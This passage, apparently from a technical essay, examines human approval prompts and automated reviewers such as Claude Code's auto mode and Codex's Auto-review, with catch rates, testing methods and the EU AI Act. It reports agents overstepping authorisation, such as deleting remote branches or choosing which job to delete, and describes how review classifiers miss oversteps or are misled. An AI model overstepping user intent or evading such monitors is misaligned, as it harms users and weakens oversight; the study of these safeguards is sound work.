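Finally, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the classifier as an alternative to human review, and it commissioned the study and reported it in an announcement promoting the product. The announcement does not list the commands, and "clearly dangerous" ones may favour a classifier designed to recognise known kinds of danger. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a less favourable result, in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

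Simon Willison, who has no stake in the product, finds the main conclusion believable. He accepts that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not behave safely, but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands (Willison, 2026). He also wants independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about prompt injection.

Commercial interest could have affected the choice of test and made the gap look larger, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the human catch rate would have to be more than six times higher to match the classifier's. A person clicking through routine commands is probably a weak safeguard. The study did not test a person who sets aside time to check one important change, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

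### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading, while acknowledging that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The second point makes the approval rate almost useless as a measure of care. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong:

| | Wrong proposals refused | Proper proposals refused | Approval rate |
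|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who catches every error | 5 of 5 | 25 of 995 | 97% |
| Reviewer who catches none | 0 of 5 | 30 of 995 | 97% |

The approval rate can set an upper limit on the share of errors that users catch. Users refuse 3% of prompts, so if 10% of proposals were wrong, they caught at most 30% of the errors. If fewer than 3% were wrong, there is no such limit, because users could have refused every error and some correct proposals.

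Developers can also use the approval rate to see how often prompts interrupt people without changing anything. At 97%, a user approves about 32 prompts for every one she refuses. That is a good reason to remove unnecessary prompts, even if users read all of them.

Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate in its earlier article, so refusals fell from 7% to 3% of prompts between the two reports. Users may have become less careful, agents may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of users and prompts may have changed.

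Users refuse 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic cites this as evidence that they examine plans more closely than single commands. That is plausible, but a plan also contains many decisions, any of which could lead the user to refuse it. If a plan has 16 steps and the user objects to each with a 3% chance, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection is

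1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 39%

Users could therefore refuse 39% of plans while giving each step no more attention than they give a command. They may also refuse a plan just to ask for a revision. The figure shows that people do use a refusal button when they want something changed, but it is not a catch rate, because nobody counted how many of the plans were wrong.

### Habituation to warnings

Habituation is a weakening response to something seen repeatedly. Security researchers studied it long before people had to approve agents' actions. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing software. In a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, people tended to accept consent dialogs without weighing their content when the dialogs resembled familiar ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* also cites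 research in which repeated exposure to warnings reduced attention.

This research makes the fall from 17% to 5% more believable, because it found similar behaviour outside a company's coding product. It also suggests that the design of the prompt matters, since a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt found that the effectiveness of browser warnings varied strongly with their design. Developers should therefore make "Delete 1,312 accounts" look different from fifty prompts to read a file.

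Some people turn off prompts that appear repeatedly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't show what the command would do to the files. Some reports belonged to both groups. A test that measures only the answers to prompts misses the first group, so a developer also needs to count how often users have switched prompts off.

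### People reviewing AI-written code

Code review offers a longer record of how people check agents' work. Agents and programmers submit changes as pull requests, which other project members can discuss and approve before adding them to the main code. These reviewers see diffs and usually have more time than someone facing a permission prompt.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents in public projects during 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less approving.

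Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. But better code would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, which rules out a general loss of strictness but would also be expected if only the agents had improved. Approvals tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which counts against improvement in the agents as the explanation, but experience and date are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience over time. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that they cannot settle the question.

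Reviewers may also become less thorough because they have too much to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year using AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

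| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| At least one automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention, and little of it went to the extra work. They didn't give the agents' work less care than other work. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments, after adjustment for size.

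Errors did not obviously rise as human review declined. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that counting reversals misses many defects, as well as incidents and code that is harder to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on its spending for AI tools. The result offers little reassurance about irreversible writes, because a team can reverse a bad code change after noticing it.

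Comparisons between agents' and people's pull requests can mislead if they mix different kinds of project. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests from agents received no review. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the people's. From their counts, at least one person took part in reviewing about 30% of the pull requests in each group. However, 26% of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests.

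Volume seems to matter in AI research projects too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected use of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally. For accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests in a quarter, the rate was below 30%.

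Other studies have mixed findings on whether AI-written code gets less scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In a survey of 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less. These answers describe intentions, and people who distrust a change may still approve it quickly when many others are waiting.

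These studies count reviews, comments and approvals without recording which changes were wrong, so none of them gives a catch rate. They do show that reviewers can become less careful when they have more to check, even when they see full diffs. Developers have to test a particular review step to learn its catch rate.

### Testing a review step with planted proposals

Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues called oversight red-teaming, in which an organisation deliberately tests whether its oversight would catch an AI system told to sabotage its work. An approval step needs a simpler version:

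1. **Write wrong proposals.** Past incidents are a good source. The set should include subtle errors, such as a filter that also matches paying customers, because obvious errors alone will overstate the catch rate.
2. **Write proper proposals that look similar**, such as the same deletion with the correct filter. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything.
3. **Make every test harmless.** The harness must never execute a test call, whatever the reviewer answers. If a test temporarily replaces a real prompt, the real call still needs its own approval.
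4. **Insert the tests rarely and at random points in ordinary sessions.** Reviewers who see many wrong proposals will become more suspicious than usual. They should know that tests occur, but not when.
5. **Record each decision** with the time it took and the number of prompts the reviewer had already answered.
6. **Tell the reviewer afterwards** and ask what led to the decision. If several people missed the same detail, the screen may be at fault.

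Suppose a company plants 200 wrong proposals and 400 legitimate ones, and its reviewers refuse 27 of the wrong ones and approve 387 of the legitimate ones. The catch rate is 27/200 = 13.5%, the unsafe approval rate is 86.5%, and the legitimate approval rate is 96.8%.

Another 200 tests would probably give a slightly different catch rate, so the company should also compute an interval. The Wilson interval works well for low rates. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of tests and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are

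[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.135 and *n* = 200, this becomes

(0.1446 ± 0.0483) / 1.0192

The interval therefore runs from 9.4% to 18.9%. Whether that is precise enough depends on the decision. Under the earlier cost assumptions, where 0.5% of proposals are wrong and a review costs $0.50, a prompt would pay for itself at the top of the interval if a wrong action costs more than about $580, and at the bottom if it costs more than about $1,160. If a typical mistake costs $20,000, the company can conclude without more tests that a prompt is better than nothing. But it still needs a better safeguard, since even at the top of the interval reviewers would approve four out of five wrong actions.

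The company should then split the results by position in the session:

| Prompts already answered | Wrong proposals refused | Catch rate (95% interval) | Proper proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 16 of 80 | 20.0% (12.7–30.0%) | 152 of 160 (95.0%) |
| 10–49 | 8 of 70 | 11.4% (5.9–21.0%) | 136 of 140 (97.1%) |
| 50 or more | 3 of 50 | 6.0% (2.1–16.2%) | 99 of 100 (99.0%) |

In this invented example, reviewers approve more of everything as the session goes on. If they were getting better at telling wrong proposals from proper ones, the catch rate would rise or hold steady while they approved more proper proposals. The catch rate falls by 14 percentage points between the first row and the last, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 25 points, so the decline is probably real but its size is very uncertain. To find out whether shorter sessions or a new screen would help, the company should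 randomly assign reviewers to the old and new versions and repeat the test.

These intervals assume that every decision is independent. Hossain and colleagues point out that treating repeated decisions by the same people this way overstates the precision, because a careless reviewer tends to be careless each time. If each reviewer answers *m* tests, and *ρ* measures how similar one person's decisions are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the effective number of tests is roughly

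*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

With 20 reviewers, ten tests each and *ρ* = 0.1, the 200 tests provide about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the interval widens to 8.2%–21.3%. Giving each person only one test, as Anthropic did, avoids this problem but requires many more reviewers.

Small tests can also make a good result look better than it is. If a team refuses all 20 wrong proposals in a test, its observed catch rate is 100%, but the lower end of the Wilson interval is 84%. Even a large number of tests can't show how reviewers would handle a type of error that nobody thought to include.

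A company with an automated reviewer can run it on the same proposals and build the two-by-two table to see whether its staff catch errors that the software misses. They may do so far more often than Anthropic's testers did, because they know the business.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness, or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Bodkin and colleagues explain that developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their capabilities and limitations, though the Act doesn't specify well how much overseers must understand. Overseers must also be able to override the system's output or stop it, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on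 a machine's output.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. An agent that cleans up the manager's customer database would probably not count as high-risk, but one that rejects job applications probably would. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so adding an approval button doesn't prove that the oversight is effective. Planted proposals would give the company some evidence of whether its reviewers notice when the agent wrongly rejects an application.

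## Giving routine approvals to an automated reviewer

People who answer dozens of routine approval prompts catch few of the actions they should reject, so some developers now let a second model answer most of the prompts. Claude Code's setting for this is called auto mode, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a similar one called Auto-review. In both, the second model reviews proposed tool calls before the harness runs them and can block them. Its catch rate doesn't necessarily fall as a session gets longer, but it has less information than the user about what the user wants.

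### How auto mode reviews a call

Anthropic built auto mode mainly to catch agents that try to help but go further than the user would allow. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a project after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic also documented this pattern in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its report on that model's testing.

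The March 2026 version of auto mode worked like this:

1. A detector scans each web page, file or other tool result for hidden instructions. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the text the agent reads.
2. When the agent proposes a call, the harness runs it at once if the call only reads or searches files, edits a file inside the project, or matches a narrow permission rule.
3. All other calls go to a classifier. Its first stage answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
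4. If the first stage flags the call, a second stage judges it again and reasons before answering.
5. If the second stage also blocks the call, the agent receives the reason, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process instead.

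The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue for its action, and removes tool results because an attacker may have written them. In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest oversteps, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

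Without the tool results, the classifier can't tell where a value came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123", it may have looked up that ID or invented it. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that keeps this information by labelling each piece of text as coming from a trusted or an outside source. For example, it can block a payment whose recipient appears only in the invoice and not in the user's request. The system beat the best competing defences on several benchmarks, but these results don't yet show that it works in a product.

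Auto mode's classifier treats everything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Auto mode should block that call because the user never named the job. The same rule justifies blocking the deletion of 1,312 customer accounts, because the manager never mentioned the filter the agent chose. But if the subscription counts appear only in a tool result, the classifier's input won't show that 1,198 of those customers are still paying.

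The classifier also checks any task the main agent gives to a helper agent. Inside the helper's session, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's request, so a task the user never wanted would look authorised. When the helper finishes, the classifier reviews everything the helper did and adds a warning to the results if it finds a problem.

### Actions auto mode does not approve

A user's explicit request can normally justify a risky action, unless the action is what Anthropic calls a "hard deny". Hard denies include sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and an organisation can add others. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A hard deny can still fail if the classifier doesn't recognise the call as a leak.

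The harness also enforces some limits itself. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode automatically approves a tool covered by an explicit "ask" rule, or a command that the harness recognises as deleting a critical path. "Deny" rules block calls in every mode, including the one that turns prompts off. A team can therefore set firm limits on particular calls without relying on the classifier.

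### False blocks and misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on real calls from its employees, on real cases of agents overstepping, and on synthetic attempts to leak data:

| Test set | Measure | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overstepping | Dangerous calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

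The second stage cut false blocks by about 95%, from roughly 850 to 40 per 10,000 calls. It also let through about 11% of the overstepping actions that the first stage had stopped. A developer who cares more about catching these actions than avoiding interruptions might prefer the first stage alone for a few especially dangerous tools.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to an ordinary user, but it is imprecise. If it represents nine misses in 52 cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases also exclude mistakes that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later.

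In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has not authorised a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

A count of blocks doesn't show whether the classifier is accurate. At Gusto, a company that makes software for small businesses, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is doing useful work. But with a false-block rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one false block in a session of 26 calls is

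1 − 0.996^26 ≈ 10%

so false blocks alone could produce Gusto's figure. Somebody would have to grade a sample of the blocks to find out how many were right.

### From a preview to the default

In under eight months, auto mode went from an optional preview to the normal way of running Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan, and recommended using it in isolated environments. In the first week of June, it reached customers who use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026). An update to the March page announced general availability on 10 July.

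On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other apps would make the same change the next week on the same three plans. By early November, the current version of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan, in the terminal and the VS Code editor, unless the settings specified otherwise.

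Later changes both tightened and loosened the controls. Anthropic's list of changes for 6 November includes one for users who have turned off usage reporting or the remote switches that control features. If Anthropic's server can't check one of their calls, Claude Code now asks the user or refuses the call. Previously it fell back on a built-in classifier, which users can still choose to keep. Three days later, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from prompting for tool calls made by "mods", a type of extension, even where the user has an "ask" rule. "Deny" rules and the organisation's policy still apply to these calls. A team that relies on "ask" rules should therefore check after each update that its prompts still appear.

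### Codex and Auto-review

Codex runs the agent's commands in a sandbox. In its ordinary "Auto" preset, described in OpenAI's documentation from March 2026, the agent could read files, edit them and run commands in the working directory without asking. It needed approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. A read-only mode allowed no changes. Outside tools labelled as destructive always required approval.

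OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it changes who reviews the agent's requests but gives the agent no extra permissions. When the agent asks to leave the sandbox, a second Codex agent answers in place of the user. This reviewer weighs the likely harm against what the user asked for, so it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), a practitioner's account of an August release, describes a new option that lets users turn on Auto-review without editing the settings file.

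| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Calls it reviews | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and file changes outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox, including file edits and network use, and outside tools that need approval |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Also the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results |
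| Repeated blocks | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, it asks the user | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, it stops the agent's current turn |

OpenAI's reviewer sees tool results, so it could notice the paying customers in a preview of the manager's deletion. It can also look up missing information with read-only checks, though it rarely does. The disadvantage of seeing tool results is that they may contain an attacker's instructions.

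If a user disagrees with a denial, Codex lets the user approve that exact action for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which sees the approval but may still refuse.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran within the sandbox without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

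The sandbox therefore removed far more reviews than the reviewer did, but it hides some actions from the reviewer. If an agent deletes the wrong file in a folder it is allowed to write to, the deletion isn't sent to Auto-review because it happens inside the sandbox. When there are too many routine requests, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox before teaching the reviewer to approve them.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, which shows that it rarely obstructs people, although some of those users may have approved requests without reading them. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which agents overstepped, and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, leak secrets or upload data. The latter figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues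 explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the extra cases because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed.

### Other automated reviewers

Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, lets users either approve each action themselves or have an automated check block actions it classifies as unsafe. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 products and found one, the agent framework CrewAI, that used a second model to check an agent against written policies. Magentic-UI's ActionGuard also uses a model to judge actions, but it sends every action the model flags to the user.

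*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published on Anthropic's website, describes a similar system that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built before auto mode existed. The engineer's program sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% of actions. The program sent sensitive actions to a person through Slack. The engineer stopped working on the program when auto mode became available.

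### Harm in flagged sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested. The sessions came only from accounts that allow the company to use their data for training and analysis.

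Users chose their own mode, and the model that graded the sessions may have made mistakes. A further problem is that Anthropic doesn't report what share of each group it flagged. Suppose its systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions. The rates of serious harm among all sessions would then be:

- manual approval: 0.001 × 6.3% = 6.3 per 100,000 sessions
- auto mode: 0.003 × 2.4% = 7.2 per 100,000 sessions

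Auto mode would look slightly worse, although the percentages among flagged sessions haven't changed. If the systems flagged both groups equally often, auto mode would have less than half the rate of harm. We can't tell from the published figures which is true. A trial that randomly assigned users to a mode and graded a sample of all their sessions would be much stronger evidence.

### Tests with synthetic attacks

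Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode for Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of all attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

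Apollo had held back some attacks, and these are the better test because Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to fit them. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of this set, the new one missed about 8%. So the changes seem to have helped with unfamiliar attacks too. The attacks were deliberately more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted, so neither miss rate applies to ordinary work.

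The comparison with Codex that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs is better evidence about the models than about their reviewers. Claude models resisted nearly every prompt injection even without auto mode, so the classifier had almost no attacks left to stop. More attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without a reviewer, and Auto-review cut that number by about 69%. The test also left out the safeguards that both companies build into their browser extensions.

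### Whether only people can supply intent

Wang and colleagues argue that a person must remain part of security decisions because only the person can supply the intent. They point out that a reviewing model judges actions against a request that is often vague, and that even a more capable model can't know what the request leaves out. They prefer rules that users state directly. A program can check exactly whether a file lies in a permitted folder, but a model has to infer whether reading a particular system file is relevant to fixing a website.

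Most of the auto mode misses Anthropic examined were mistakes about what the user had agreed to, which supports this argument. But a reviewer doesn't always need to know what the user wants. If it recognises that the request leaves this unclear, it can block the call and let the agent ask. For the manager's database, this works if the classifier detects that she never defined "inactive", rather than treating her general request as permission for any deletion that fits the word.

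They also cite industry practice. As of April 2026, 15 of the 21 products they surveyed had some form of approval prompt, and none used a model to check every action against the user's original request. These counts come from public documents and don't measure whether the prompts caught errors. The counts are also out of date as a guide to normal practice, because Claude Code, one of the 21, now starts with a model as the reviewer. Their claim that no product relies on a model alone still holds for Claude Code, which has fixed rules and returns to the user after repeated blocks.

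Anthropic argues that people who see too many prompts approve almost anything. The 13.6% catch rate among its paid testers supports this for routine commands. If a user clicks "allow" without reading the prompt, it doesn't help that only she knows which customers to keep.

But the fact that reviewers get tired is a reason to prompt them less often, more than a reason to drop human review. In OpenAI's snapshot, the user would have seen 720 prompts under manual approval and 3 with Auto-review. Nobody has shown that a person who sees 3 prompts would be as careless as one who sees 720. The content of the prompt also matters. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people whose screen showed the most information refused about three quarters of unsafe proposals. Wang and colleagues add that people heeded browser security warnings more often after designers made them simpler and less frequent.

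Wang and colleagues accept that software could approve low-risk actions and ask a person about high-risk ones, and Anthropic still wants people to review some changes. They differ mainly on how much to trust a model to decide which actions are low-risk. If the model wrongly classifies an action as safe, the action runs without a prompt, so the user has no chance to correct the error.

### Errors that the agent and reviewer share

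A reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. At launch, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so if a user also chose that model for the agent, the same model proposed and reviewed the action. Auto-review's first version used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking to review an agent from the same company.

A second judgement from the same model can still be useful because the reviewer has a different task and different information. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent trained to finish tasks may treat an approval as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Anthropic's classifier also can't read the agent's justification. But a separate reviewer won't help if it and the agent both assume that a resource named "test" contains nothing important.

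Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker's instructions could steer both the agent and its reviewer, and that greater capability alone doesn't solve this. Anthropic reduces the risk by hiding tool results from the classifier. OpenAI reports that its testers sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands, and it doesn't expect this type of system to provide guarantees. It also warns that Auto-review won't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intent, because it could make its request look harmless or stay inside the sandbox.

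Auto mode missed 17% of agents' real oversteps but only 5.7% of synthetic data leaks, perhaps partly because the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent. Leaks may also be easier to recognise than misunderstandings about consent. A developer could test these explanations by collecting real mistakes by one company's agent and having models from several companies review them. If the agent's own model missed more of them than equally capable models from other companies, shared errors would be the more likely cause.

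Until somebody does this, a developer should measure a reviewer on mistakes the agent actually makes, and measure it again after replacing either the agent's model or the reviewer's. A developer who tests only with invented attacks may get a miss rate much lower than the true one.

### Changes that people should still review

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, even though its testers missed most dangerous commands. The advice is consistent with a warning in its earlier engineering post that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

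Some of the customers in Vorwerck's article follow similar rules. An engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on production servers and live services, and checks each call by hand. Engineers at Nuro and at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, approve messages to other people themselves. Anthropic selected these customers for a promotional article, so their examples show how some teams divide the work, but not how well that division works.

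Switching modes by hand works only if the user remembers to do it. An "ask" rule for the production tools is safer, because Claude Code then pauses for those calls even in auto mode. It also means the classifier no longer decides whether those calls are high-stakes.

A rough calculation shows when the extra review is worthwhile. As in the earlier examples, suppose that 0.5% of proposals are wrong and a wrong one costs $20,000. If the automated reviewer misses 17% of them, the expected loss that remains is

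0.005 × 0.17 × $20,000 = $17 per proposal

A careful five-minute review at $60 an hour costs $5. Ignoring the cost of wrongly refused proposals, the review pays for itself if the person catches at least about 29% ($5/$17) of the errors that the software missed. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that got past the classifier, so giving reviewers five more minutes with the same bare prompt may not be enough. They need information that the classifier lacked, such as a preview showing 1,198 active subscriptions. If a wrong action costs only $100, the remaining loss is less than nine cents, so a $5 review is not worth it however good the preview is.
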